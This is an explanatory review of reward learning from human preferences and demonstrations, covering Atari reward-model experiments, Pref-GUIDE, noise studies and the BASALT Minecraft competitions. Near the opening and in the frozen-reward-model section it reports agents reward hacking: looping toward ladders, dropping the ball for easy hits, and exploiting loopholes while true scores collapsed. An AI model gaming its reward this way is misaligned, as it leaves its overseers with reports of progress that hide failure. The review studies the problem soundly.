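Annotators also judged clips on things that the score does not count. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game deducts no points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit when play restarted. This reward hacking resulted from what the annotators had asked for.

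As in 2017, the contractors were told to judge only what happened in the clip, but they favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Ibarz and colleagues had expected such guidance to help in games where points are rare, but it produced what they call reward pits, in which the agent got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour.

If annotators prefer clips in which the character walks towards a ladder, the reward model learns to reward walking towards ladders. The agent can then collect the reward repeatedly by walking up to the ladder, stepping back and approaching it again, without ever climbing. Giving similar credit for progress helped the agent in the 2017 Enduro experiment because approaching a car usually leads to passing it. Demonstrations are a safer way to guide exploration because they show the whole route.

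### Training on a frozen reward model

To find out how good the learned rewards were, the team stopped updating the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although rewards that no longer change might be expected to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

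In those three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found loopholes in the reward model. One source of loopholes was timing. The predicted reward usually matched the score well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that arrives at slightly the wrong moment.

The original agents had trained alongside the same reward models without this collapse. In normal training, as in 2017, comparisons of the agent's current play could correct an exploit soon after it appeared. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the score, especially when some labels were wrong, but found lasting reward hacking only after feedback stopped. They concluded that continuing feedback is effective at preventing such hacking in Atari games.

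That conclusion is strongest for synthetic labels. The program that assigns them always picks the clip with the higher score, however convincing an exploit looks. Human annotators have to recognise an exploit from a very short clip, and more answers from the same annotators would not have corrected the preference for hitting the ball in Pong. The team could tell that the agents were failing only by checking the game scores, because the predicted reward alone would have suggested steady improvement.

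### Later methods that use both signals

Training on demonstrations first and preferences afterwards has become the usual way to combine them. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, point out that with this order the reward model may lose what it learned from the demonstrations, or the agent may never use it. Several later methods therefore train one reward on both signals together.

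Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, treat training as a game between a policy, which is trained to collect as much reward as possible, and a reward function, which is trained to satisfy a list of rankings. The rankings always place the expert above the agent's current behaviour, and can also include people's preferences between imperfect attempts. Microsoft Research's *Unifying learning from preferences and demonstration via a ranking game* explains that even unlimited expert demonstrations cannot show a robot which of two imperfect behaviours is closer to the goal. Automatic labels also ranked the expert above the agent in 2018, but only for the agent's first clips.

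The reward function learns by regression towards fixed targets. For each ranked pair, the target is 0 at every moment of the worse behaviour and a chosen number k at every moment of the better one. The program can also blend two trajectories to create more examples. If k is 10, a blend of 30% expert and 70% agent has a target of 3.

Sikchi and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that saw the expert's movements but not the actions that produced them. Earlier methods of this kind failed to open a door or turn a pen in a robotic hand, even with more expert data. The ranking game solved both tasks after the researchers added rankings of just ten trajectories, calculated from the true reward. But the learned reward functions were not robust enough to reuse, which is consistent with the frozen-model results on Atari.

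Adversarial imitation learning trains a network called a discriminator to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations, and rewards the agent for behaviour that the discriminator classifies as a demonstration. This reward changes as the agent learns. Once the agent imitates perfectly, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything and cannot rank two trajectories, so the method is hard to combine with preferences.

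Taranovic, Kupcsik and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Preferences*, solved this by correcting for the agent's own policy. Their network estimates the log ratio of the agent's probability of taking an action to the demonstrator's. Subtracting this estimate from the log of the agent's probability leaves the log of the demonstrator's probability, which does not depend on the agent. They sum the result over each trajectory and penalise the network only when the preferred trajectory has the lower total. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps pushing two totals apart after their order is correct, and it made training less stable in their tests.

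In a simulated window-opening task, a few comparisons made up for poor demonstrations. With nine imperfect demonstrations and no comparisons, the robot succeeded 28% of the time. One comparison every 5,000 steps raised this to 92%. With nine expert demonstrations, the robot succeeded 87% of the time without comparisons, and adding them at the same rate hardly changed this.

*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that training one network on both losses may pull it in conflicting directions. The method is still used for comparison. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) adapts it to generate simulated traffic in which a driving agent trains. The agent's crash rate was 0.29, compared with 0.34 after training on replayed traffic. When the experimenters instead made all the preference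 pairs at the start, using the untrained agent's results, the crash rate rose to 0.38. This is another case of feedback on early behaviour going out of date, although here a program supplied all the preferences.

Brown and colleagues call their own method LEOPARD. It accepts preferences, good demonstrations, examples of what not to do, and rankings within each set. Its formula extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to larger groups. The probability that a trajectory beats everything ranked below it is

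exp(R(best)) / (exp(R(best)) + sum of exp(R) over the trajectories below it)

If a demonstration has a total reward of 2 and three attempts by the agent each have 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 3 × 2.72), or 0.48. With only one such attempt, the formula gives 0.73, the same as Bradley–Terry.

LEOPARD outperformed both adversarial imitation with preferences and the usual two-stage training on all four tasks tested, which included two simulated walking robots and a lunar lander. The best combination of feedback varied by task, with good demonstrations alone scoring highest on two, demonstrations with preferences on another, and all feedback types together on the last.

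The method ranks good demonstrations above everything the agent does, including its future behaviour. In Enduro, that ranking would be wrong once the agent drove better than the tester. Brown and colleagues would not have had a serious problem with this, because their demonstrators were agents already trained on the true reward. They leave video games to future work.

The main tests of these later methods all used synthetic preferences. Yang and colleagues used real people's answers in their Atari experiment, and report better results than the competing methods on all five games they tried. But their agents learned from a fixed collection of recordings, so the experiment did not test whether people can spot and correct an agent's exploits as it learns.

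## Live scores from many people, converted into comparisons

People can score an agent live without the interruption of comparing clips, but live scores are harder to learn from. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) took live scores that others had already collected, converted them into pairwise preferences, and trained reward models on those preferences.

Live scoring goes back to TAMER (2009), whose agent takes whichever action it predicts the trainer will score highest. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) used a neural network to extend TAMER to screen images. People who gave 15 minutes of feedback on Atari Bowling often trained an agent that played better than they did. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) added the person's score to the game's own reward and collected the feedback that Ji and Chen used.

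The 50 participants in GUIDE were adults with no training in the games or the algorithms. Each moved a mouse over a window to give the agent a score between −1 and 1 at every step. Earlier methods offered buttons for good, neutral and bad instead. Because people react late, the program moved every score back by 2 seconds in one game and 1 second in the other two. The researchers chose these delays by trying the task themselves and used the same ones for everybody.

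The three games were:

- **Bowling:** a modified Atari game of ten rolls, in which the agent chooses where to release the ball, when to start steering it and in which direction. The reward is the number of pins hit.
- **Find Treasure:** a maze in which the agent sees only the parts it has explored. It gets 10 points for reaching the treasure and loses 1 for every step, with a limit of 15 seconds.
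- **Hide and Seek:** a similar maze in which the agent chases a hider that follows fixed rules.

### Why the scores are hard to use directly

GUIDE trained a network to predict a person's scores so that the network could later replace the person. This works badly if the person's standard changes. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward an agent for exploring at first, but later give the same behaviour lower scores because they expect the agent to head for the goal. Suppose a person gives 0.6 to a moment early on and −0.2 to an identical one later. The prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.2, which is off by 0.4 both times.

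To check for this, Ji and Chen looked for clips from the same session that were nearly identical but at least 100 time steps apart. The examples they show, all from one participant, received very different scores. Across the 50 participants, similar clips mostly did not get similar scores, though the pattern was weaker in Bowling. This shows that the scores are inconsistent, but not that standards drifted, since a lapse of attention or a slow reaction would have the same effect.

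Scores may also drift as the agent improves. Zhang and colleagues describe in their 2021 survey how trainers may praise an agent warmly for a small improvement, then stop once it behaves that way consistently. COACH, a rival to TAMER, therefore treats a score as a judgement of how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

People also differ from each other. The survey cites findings that some trainers mainly reward, some mainly punish and some hardly respond, and that experience training pets can affect which they do. In GUIDE, participants first took six short tests of skills such as reaction time and mentally rotating shapes. Those who scored higher generally trained better agents.

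### From scores to comparisons

The conversion works on one person's recording at a time:

1. Each recorded moment consists of three consecutive screen images, the agent's actions and the person's score. There are about two moments a second.
2. The program takes ten consecutive moments, which cover 5 seconds, and pairs each with every other. This gives 45 pairs.
3. In each pair, the moment with the higher score becomes the preferred one. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, which is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, the program records a tie.
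4. The window moves forward by one moment, and the program repeats steps 2 and 3 until the recording ends.
5. A reward model for that person trains on all the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. A tie has the label 0.5.

Suppose Ana and Ben score the same three moments in Find Treasure, all within 5 seconds:

| Moment | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters an unexplored corridor | 0.80 | −0.10 |
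| It stands still | 0.30 | −0.70 |
| It turns back | 0.25 | −0.65 |

Ana scores generously and Ben strictly, but the conversion gives them identical labels. Both prefer the corridor to standing still and to turning back. Each scored standing still and turning back only 0.05 apart, which counts as a tie, so the labels don't show that Ana and Ben put those two in opposite orders.

The raw scores would mislead a network trained on both people's scores, because Ana gives standing still a higher score than Ben gives exploring. In the experiment, each participant watched a different agent. If Ana's agent had mostly stood still and Ben's had mostly explored, the network could have learned that standing still is better.

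The same reasoning applies to one person over time. If Ana becomes stricter over several minutes, both scores in any 5-second window fall by about the same amount, and their order does not change.

Ten minutes of scoring contains about 1,200 moments, which give roughly 10,750 different pairs, nearly twice the 5,500 comparisons people made for each Atari game in 2017. The conversion adds no information to the 1,200 scores and loses some, because it discards the size of each difference and never compares moments far apart. It also makes timing more important. If a person reacts half a second later than the program assumes, a score meant for one moment goes to its neighbour, and the program may record the wrong preference between them.

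### Combining the reward models

Ji and Chen call the method described so far Pref-GUIDE Individual. A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, relabels every pair using all 50 people's reward models. Each model adds 1 to a total if it predicts a higher reward for the first clip, 0.5 if its two predictions are nearly equal, and 0 if it predicts a higher reward for the second. The new label is the total divided by 50, and a final reward model is trained on these labels.

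If 40 models favour the first clip, 6 favour the second and 4 favour neither, the label is (40 + 2) / 50 = 0.84. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 0.84 when the first clip's reward is 1.66 higher than the second's. If 30 models favour the first clip and 20 favour the second, the label is 0.6 and the difference in reward is 0.41. The consensus reward therefore depends on how many people's models favour a clip, not on how strongly those people feel about it.

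### Learning after the people have left

The participants scored the agent for 5 minutes in Bowling and 10 in each of the maze games. Ji and Chen then restored the agents from files saved when the feedback stopped and trained them for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the mazes, with a reward model scoring them instead of the participants.

They compared both versions with GUIDE, whose model predicts raw scores, and with DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that received only the game's reward. In the maze games, they also gave DDPG a reward designed by experts, based on how much of the maze the agent had explored and how close it was to its target.

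With feedback from the 15 people who did best on the tests, Pref-GUIDE Individual beat GUIDE in all three games. With feedback from all 50 people, it fell slightly behind GUIDE in Find Treasure. So converting the scores helps when the person gives good feedback, but does not make up for poor feedback.

Pref-GUIDE Voting had the best results in both groups, and did about as well with all 50 people as with the top 15. In both maze games, it beat DDPG with the expert-designed reward. The reward models stayed fixed during this second phase. Agents found loopholes in fixed reward models in the 2018 Atari experiments, but the agents' success in the games suggests that nothing similar happened here.

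Part of this advantage may come from having more data. Fifty people scoring for ten minutes each provide more than eight hours of feedback per maze game, while GUIDE's model learns from one person's ten minutes. Ji and Chen therefore also trained a single reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons. Voting did better than the pooled model in the maze games. For Bowling, they contradict themselves, saying both that voting did better in all three games and that pooling did better in Bowling. Voting also beat a simple majority rule, which gives a 26–24 split the same label as a unanimous vote.

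Further tests on the top 15 people's feedback supported the two main choices in the conversion. Results got worse when the program paired moments from anywhere in the recording, and when it treated even small differences in score as preferences. But the study didn't train any agent on people's direct comparisons of clips, so it is unclear whether converted scores are as useful.

Ji and Chen believe that voting works by diluting the noise from less consistent people, but a more likely explanation is that every model makes some mistakes, most of which cancel out. Their vote counts suggest that the noise is not confined to people with low test scores. In Find Treasure, the 15 people with the lowest test scores made up 30% of the group, and the models trained on their feedback cast 29.8% of the winning votes, almost the same share as the top 15's models (29.9%).

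### Errors that depend on what is shown

Mistakes cancel out only if different people make different ones. If 50 people each have an independent 30% chance of choosing the wrong clip, the chance that a majority chooses wrongly is about 1 in 1,000. But if a wall hides the treasure, most of them may make the same mistake, and adding more people will not help.

Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) studied errors of this kind in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Most earlier work, including the Atari experiments with their 10% allowance for errors, assumes that wrong answers are equally likely on every pair. Li and colleagues instead made the chance of an error depend on the clips, for example on how similar they were.

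The agents in the experiments were mainly simulated walking robots and robot arms, and none played video games. A program, rather than human annotators, gave answers based on the true reward, then reversed some of them. The main learning method was RIME, which is designed to find and correct wrong answers by looking for those that differ sharply from the reward model's predictions.

The table gives average final scores for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Every row has the same share of wrong answers, but on different pairs.

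| Wrong answers | Errors at random | Errors on clips with similar movements | Errors on clips with similar predicted rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 652 | 585 | 550 |
| 20% | 555 | 568 | 455 |
| 30% | 473 | 381 | 182 |
| 40% | 309 | 270 | 2 |

The last column has the lowest scores because RIME has little chance of finding those errors. When the reward model predicts a probability near 0.5, neither answer differs sharply from the prediction, so RIME can't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one.

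Across three simulated robots and eight kinds of error, targeted errors did more harm than random ones in 20 of 24 cases when 10% of answers were wrong, but in only 11 of 24 when 20% were wrong. Each average comes from five runs, and results often varied widely between runs. With 40% wrong answers, a walking robot scored 360 when the errors fell on similar movements and 120 when they were random. Confusing two nearly identical clips may do little harm, since their true rewards are also nearly identical.

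Li and colleagues found more evidence for this when they used Qwen2.5-VL, an AI model that can interpret images, as the annotator. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the smallest version was wrong 46% of the time, but the agent still learned because most mistakes involved poles at very similar angles. An agent trained with the same share of random errors failed completely. In a simulated football task, Qwen sometimes missed a ball that was partly hidden by the goal, and no version trained an agent that could solve the task.

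This suggests that Pref-GUIDE's rule for near-ties removes some of the less harmful errors, but that the more harmful ones could survive the vote if most people make them. One example could be the Atari contractors' liking for clips in which the agent seemed to explore, a preference that led to reward pits. Li and colleagues leave the question of how often people make such errors to future studies.

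### When players want different things

Ji and Chen treat disagreement as noise, which is reasonable for their three games because everyone had the same aim. The instructions in *CREW* (2024), which describes the platform the games ran on, were to help the agent get the highest bowling score, or find the treasure or catch the hider as quickly as possible, so a person who preferred a slow agent would have misunderstood the task.

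Players choosing a companion for an adventure game have no such shared aim. Suppose 30 of them want it to stay close and protect them, and 20 want it to run ahead and fight. Every pair that shows this difference gets a label of 0.6. The agent is trained to maximize reward, so it will stay close whenever it can rather than run ahead 40% of the time, and 20 players will get a companion they do not want.

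If the players are evenly divided, the label is 0.5, the same as if none of them had a preference. Training on that label doesn't teach the reward model to favour either style, so the agent's behaviour will depend on whatever else affects its reward. Fractional labels preserve the size of a disagreement, but not who disagreed or why.

Research on language models suggests that such disagreements are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined cases where annotators disagreed and traced most of them to causes such as unclear tasks and differences in response style, rather than noise. *Whose?*, a Stanford textbook chapter on learning from preferences, points out that a technical choice about how to combine people's answers is also a judgement about whose preferences matter. Giving each person's model one vote, for example, favours the majority.

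One alternative is to keep a separate reward model for each player, as Pref-GUIDE Individual does. Each agent then learns from one player's preferences, but also from that player's mistakes, and the results in Find Treasure show that the harm from the mistakes can outweigh the benefit. Voting only among players with similar tastes might reduce the mistakes while preserving differences in taste, though Ji and Chen did not try it.

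Another approach is to train one reward model for everyone and give it a second input that represents the individual user. *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how, in an existing method of this kind, the network may learn to ignore the second input when each user gives few answers. The model then scores behavior the same way for every user.

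## The BASALT competitions on Minecraft tasks that have no score

The games in the Atari and maze experiments always had a score, even when the experimenters hid it from the agent. A game can also reveal its goal without a score. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) point out in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* that Atari agents driven only by curiosity tend to score well, because a player who does the wrong thing often gets stuck or dies. They wanted a test in which the goal could come only from people, and they chose Minecraft because its players pursue so many different goals. Their competition, MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), ran in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

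### The tasks and the rules

Each team submitted an agent for each of four tasks. The organisers described the tasks in a few sentences of English and provided no reward. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reprints the 2022 instructions, which are shortened in the table. The last column gives the average length of the human demonstrations, taken from *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), a dataset that came out of the competitions.

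| Task | What the agent has to do | Time limit | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | Find a cave without digging down from the surface, and end the episode inside it | 3 minutes | 60 seconds |
| Waterfall | Make a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then take a scenic picture of it | 5 minutes | 84 seconds |
| Animal pen | Build a pen with a gate beside a village house and get at least two animals of the same kind into it, without harming the village | 5 minutes | 119 seconds |
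| House | Build a house in the style of the village, without harming the village, and give a brief tour of it | 12 minutes | 391 seconds |

Minecraft has no camera, so the agent's view at the moment it ended the episode counted as its picture.

The organisers supplied recordings of people doing each task. Each recording has 20 steps a second, and each step includes a screen image and the player's keyboard and mouse input. Teams could use any method, including hand-written scripts, and could collect more feedback, but they could not extract hidden information from the game, such as whether the agent was in a village.

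To check for cheating, the organisers retrained the leading agents from the teams' code. Retraining could take up to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback, which each team could divide among the four tasks.

### How the judges' answers became ratings

A judge watched videos of two agents attempting the same task in the same world, then chose the better attempt or called a draw. The competition used these comparisons only to rank finished agents, although reward models are trained on the same kind of data. A team that wanted to train its agent on comparisons had to collect them separately, and the ten-hour limit applied to any it needed during retraining.

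The organisers converted the judges' answers into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft researchers developed for matching players in online games. TrueSkill keeps two numbers for each agent: an estimate of its skill, m, and a standard deviation, u, which measures the uncertainty of that estimate. Ignoring draws, the predicted chance that agent A beats agent B is

P(A beats B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(2β² + u_A² + u_B²))

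Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is 0.5 at zero and rises towards 1. The constant β allows for variation from one attempt to the next, and is 4.17 in TrueSkill's standard settings. The uncertainty u was typically about 0.7 by the end of the 2021 judging. With these values, an agent rated 4 points above another has a 75% chance of winning a comparison.

As in the Bradley–Terry model, only the difference between the two skills matters. A surprising result changes the ratings more than an expected one, and a new agent's rating changes faster than that of an agent that has played many matches. A draw moves the two ratings closer together. Elo, the chess rating system, is similar but gives no measure of uncertainty, which is one reason Milani and colleagues prefer TrueSkill.

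The organisers then put the ratings for the four tasks on a common scale:

normalised score = (rating − mean rating) / max(standard deviation of the ratings, 1)

A team's overall score is its average over the four tasks. The minimum of 1 in the denominator prevents tiny differences from deciding the competition. If every agent fails to build a house and the standard deviation of their ratings is only 0.2, an agent rated 0.2 above the mean scores 0.2 instead of the 1.0 it would score without the minimum.

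These scores depend on which agents took part, so a score from 2021 cannot be compared directly with one from 2022.

### The 2021 winners

About 300 people registered in 2021, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. The table shows the top three teams and the organisers' baseline, which used behavioural cloning.

| Team | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
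| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| Obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |

The fourth team scored 0.05 and the last −0.49. Three teams did worse than the baseline.

**KAIROS** combined learning with hand-written rules. Its agent followed a state machine, a program that moves through set stages. One network, trained on about 82,000 images labelled by people, recognised what was in view, such as a cave, water or animals. Another learned to walk around by imitating the movements in the demonstrations. Scripts controlled most of the agent's other behaviour, such as ending the episode in the cave task once the first network was confident that the agent was inside a cave. The team won because of its score on the waterfall task, since its other three scores average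 about −0.05. In separate comparisons, judges also chose its agents as the most human-like.

**Obsidian** used inverse Q-learning, or IQ-Learn, which learns from demonstrations alone. IQ-Learn rearranges the equation behind ordinary Q-learning to get the reward from the values:

reward = Q(s, a) − γV(s′)

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in situation s, V(s′) is the value of the next situation, and γ is a number just below 1. If the action has a value of 2.0, the next situation has a value of 1.5 and γ is 0.99, the implied reward is 2.0 − 0.99 × 1.5, or about 0.52.

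Training raises this implied reward for the demonstrators' actions relative to the agent's. The agent favours actions with high Q-values, so a single network supplies both the reward and the policy. This avoids the repeated reinforcement learning that makes most inverse reinforcement learning slow.

Obsidian's agent also practised in the game during training, and its network had a memory of earlier steps. This memory helped it swim, which requires repeating the same action for a long time, and stay near its waterfall to take the picture. The team used almost the same method for all four tasks and scored above average on each.

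**NotYourRL** based its method on the 2018 Atari experiments, which combined Deep Q-learning from demonstrations with a reward model. The team did not have time to collect people's answers, so a program labelled pairs of clips by three rules:

- A clip from a human demonstration is better than a clip of the agent.
- A clip of the agent is better than a clip of random play.
- A clip from later in an episode is better than an earlier one, because success usually comes near the end.

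The reward model correctly predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent's behaviour. The team therefore submitted the agent it had trained by imitation alone, which came third overall and had the best score for animal pens.

The 80% figure measures agreement with the program's rules, not with human judgement. A reward model could reach it while learning very little about the task. If people turn the camera smoothly and the agent turns it in jerks, a model that rewards smooth turning will nearly always prefer the demonstration, but smooth turning does not get animals into a pen. The team similarly suggested that the good and bad examples were easy to tell apart but may have contained too little information about the task. They thought human answers would probably have helped, but did not test this. In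 the 2018 experiments, automatic labels had only supplemented comparisons based on the game's score.

None of the top teams used live human feedback, and only about five teams did more than modify or extend the baseline. Shah and colleagues say that, without a score, teams could not easily tell whether a change had improved their agent. They also say that the top three teams were so close that another round of judging could have changed their order.

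### The 2022 entries

For 2022 the organisers wanted teams to improve an agent that could already play, so they provided VPT (Video PreTraining), a family of Minecraft models from OpenAI. There is plenty of Minecraft video on the internet, but it does not show which keys the players pressed. OpenAI therefore paid people to record about 2,000 hours of play with their keyboard and mouse actions, and trained a network to work out each action from the images before and after it. This is easier than choosing an action, because the result is already visible. The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of internet video, and a second network learned to play from that video by behavioural cloning.

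The 2022 agents all started from VPT and could find their way around the world. They differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. Their scores appear below with those of two expert players, a random agent, and a baseline made by fine-tuning VPT with behavioral cloning.

| Agent | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
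| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

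GoUp used a fine-tuned VPT model to walk the agent around and other networks to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. The team labelled about 26,000 images to train the recognition networks. Once the agent had found its target, scripts controlled it. The house-building script ran fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and doors, and used lines in the screen image to keep the agent facing the right way.

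UniTeam's agent copied actions directly from the demonstrations. VPT converted each recorded situation, a short run of images and actions, into a list of numbers. The agent used VPT to convert its current situation in the same way, found the recorded one with the most similar numbers and repeated what the player had done next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps (6.4 seconds).

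The third-placed team, voggite, improved on cloning by giving rare actions more weight. It also hard-coded what the agent did after some important actions. For example, once the agent had poured out the water, it started climbing down the mountain to take a picture.

### How KAIROS added preferences to imitation

KAIROS took a different approach from the one that had won in 2021. Its new method, Preference-Based IQ-Learning, combined the 2022 demonstrations with people's comparisons:

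1. The agent, which is built on VPT, attempts the task.
2. People compare videos of its attempts, and a reward model attached to VPT learns from their answers through the Bradley–Terry formula.
3. The network that estimates action values trains on a sum of two losses. The IQ-Learn loss favours what the demonstrators did, and a reinforcement-learning loss favours actions that lead to high predicted reward.
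4. The policy trains on those values, with one penalty for departing from the demonstrators' actions and another for changing too much in a single update.
5. The agent makes new attempts with the updated policy, and the process repeats.

The demonstrations show the agent how to do the task, and the comparisons can correct what it does. But KAIROS scored −0.36, slightly below the cloning baseline. KABasalt, which also aimed to train a reward model on people's preferences, scored −0.38. The KABasalt team spent much of its effort making VPT work with existing software for learning from people. Both teams won research prizes for their ideas.

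These results do not show that preferences are useless for such tasks. Neither team's leaderboard score can be compared with a matching run without preferences, and training had to fit within four days on an old graphics card. Ten hours of feedback may also be too little. The competition's judges needed 273 hours for 3,049 comparisons, or 5.4 minutes each. At that rate, ten hours would provide about 110 comparisons, or 28 per task, whereas the 2017 Atari agents received 5,500 per game. The judges also answered other questions and explained their choices, so annotators who only had to pick a video would be faster, but judging a whole attempt at building a house still takes much longer than judging a 1.7-second Atari clip.

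### Why scripts won

Almost all of GoUp's lead over UniTeam came from the waterfall and house tasks. On the other tasks, UniTeam's advantage in finding caves was about as large as GoUp's advantage in penning animals.

Making a waterfall depends on pouring water, which may take only one of the 1,680 steps in an average demonstration. If a cloned policy gives that action a probability of 0.001, the loss at that step is 6.9, but this adds only 0.004 to the average loss over the recording. Training therefore does little to correct the mistake. The 2021 cloning baseline learned to walk up to existing waterfalls but rarely made one, and Shah and colleagues suggest this as the likely reason. A script pours the water when the agent reaches a suitable place.

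Building a house takes a player about 7,800 steps on average, and a cloned agent that misplaces a block soon ends up in a situation that the recordings do not cover. A script, by contrast, can put up a wall the same way every time.

The rules also suited scripted agents, because teams knew the four tasks in advance and the main prizes depended only on the judges' ratings. Milani and colleagues acknowledge that a team can do well in this kind of contest without following its intent, so they gave separate prizes for research. GoUp and the 2021 KAIROS agent still relied heavily on human teaching, but mostly in the form of labelled images and code, which would need more work for a fifth task.

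### Draws and the BEDD dataset

In 2021, judges called a draw in 80% of comparisons. In 2022, the rate was 28% for caves, 31% for waterfalls and 44% each for pens and houses. Better agents may have made the differences easier to see, but the organisers had also replaced the judges, a small group of contractors, with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The new judges had to pass a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and give a reason for each choice. The organisers discarded 417 low-quality answers, which left 3,049 from 65 people.

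BEDD contains these answers along with the demonstrations. It has 26 million pairs of images and actions from nearly 14,000 videos, which total 361 hours of play. Its 95% success rate for the demonstrations is only the share in which the player ended the episode, rather than dying or running out of time.

The judges also answered narrower questions, such as which player seemed more human-like, and their answers showed weaknesses that the overall ratings did not. GoUp made waterfalls about as often as the human players, but was much worse at choosing a location and taking a good picture. A test that only checked for flowing water would have missed most of this difference. GoUp was also reasonably good at reaching areas likely to have caves, but often failed to find the cave itself, perhaps because its cave detector was poor.

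Researchers can compare a new agent with recordings of the 17 agents in BEDD, including the two human experts, without repeating all the earlier judging. Milani and colleagues also suggest using the data to develop automatic judges, but they warn against training agents on simple substitutes for judgement. For example, players building a house typically click the right mouse button, which places blocks, about 180 times, but an agent could click that often without building anything useful.

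### The same tasks in 2026

Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, tested an agent called Mirror on all four tasks. Mirror learns from videos of people playing, without a record of their actions. It uses two networks:

1. A video planner, fine-tuned on videos of people doing the task, looks at what has happened so far and generates a short video of what should happen next.
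2. A second network guesses which action would produce that change. The agent takes this action, with some random variation.
3. The game shows what the action really did, and the second network trains on the result.

The second network starts with no knowledge of the controls. A wrong guess is still useful, because it shows what that action does. If the agent fails to make the planned change, the planner keeps proposing it until a random variation produces the right action, which the network can then learn from. Mirror practised for only five hours of game time in the BASALT experiment. In another version, the second network learned from human recordings that included the actions.

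The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror, without recorded actions | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, with recorded actions | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| UniTeam | 64% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| KAIROS (IQ-Learn) | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cloning from VPT | 27% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GROOT | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| STEVE-1 | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
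| GoUp | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| Human players | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

GROOT and STEVE-1 are later Minecraft models that follow instructions. Two newer models of this kind, JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA, did no better.

Mirror is close to human performance at finding caves, and Ryu and colleagues believe it is the first agent to make waterfalls through learned behaviour alone. They also say it outperforms methods with hand-engineered knowledge of the tasks. But it outperforms GoUp only at finding caves, unless it also has recorded actions. GoUp's scripts are still far ahead on houses, and no learned agent completed a pen or a house.

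The agents' success rates all match whole numbers of successes out of eleven, the number of test worlds that BEDD specifies for each task. If each agent had eleven attempts, the difference between 36% and 45% is a single success, so it means little.

Success rates also do not reflect some of what the judges saw in 2022. GoUp's success rate for houses was 91%, close to the human rate of 100%, but its rating for houses was 1.11, while the two human players were rated 2.34 and 2.28.

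### Preferences that change only the goal

Mirror does not learn from preferences, but Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Goal Tuning*, used them to improve GROOT and STEVE-1 on simpler Minecraft tasks, such as collecting wood. Each model converts an instruction (an example video for GROOT, text for STEVE-1) into a list of numbers called a goal vector, which guides the policy's actions. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the goal vector and left the policy unchanged.

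They first collected about a hundred attempts with the original goal vector, and paired some of the best with some of the worst. Training then looks for a new vector that makes the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. For an attempt A, let

L(A) = sum over its steps of ln [π(a | s, new goal) / π(a | s, old goal)]

The loss for a pair in which A is better than B is

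loss = ln(1 + exp(−b(L(A) − L(B))))

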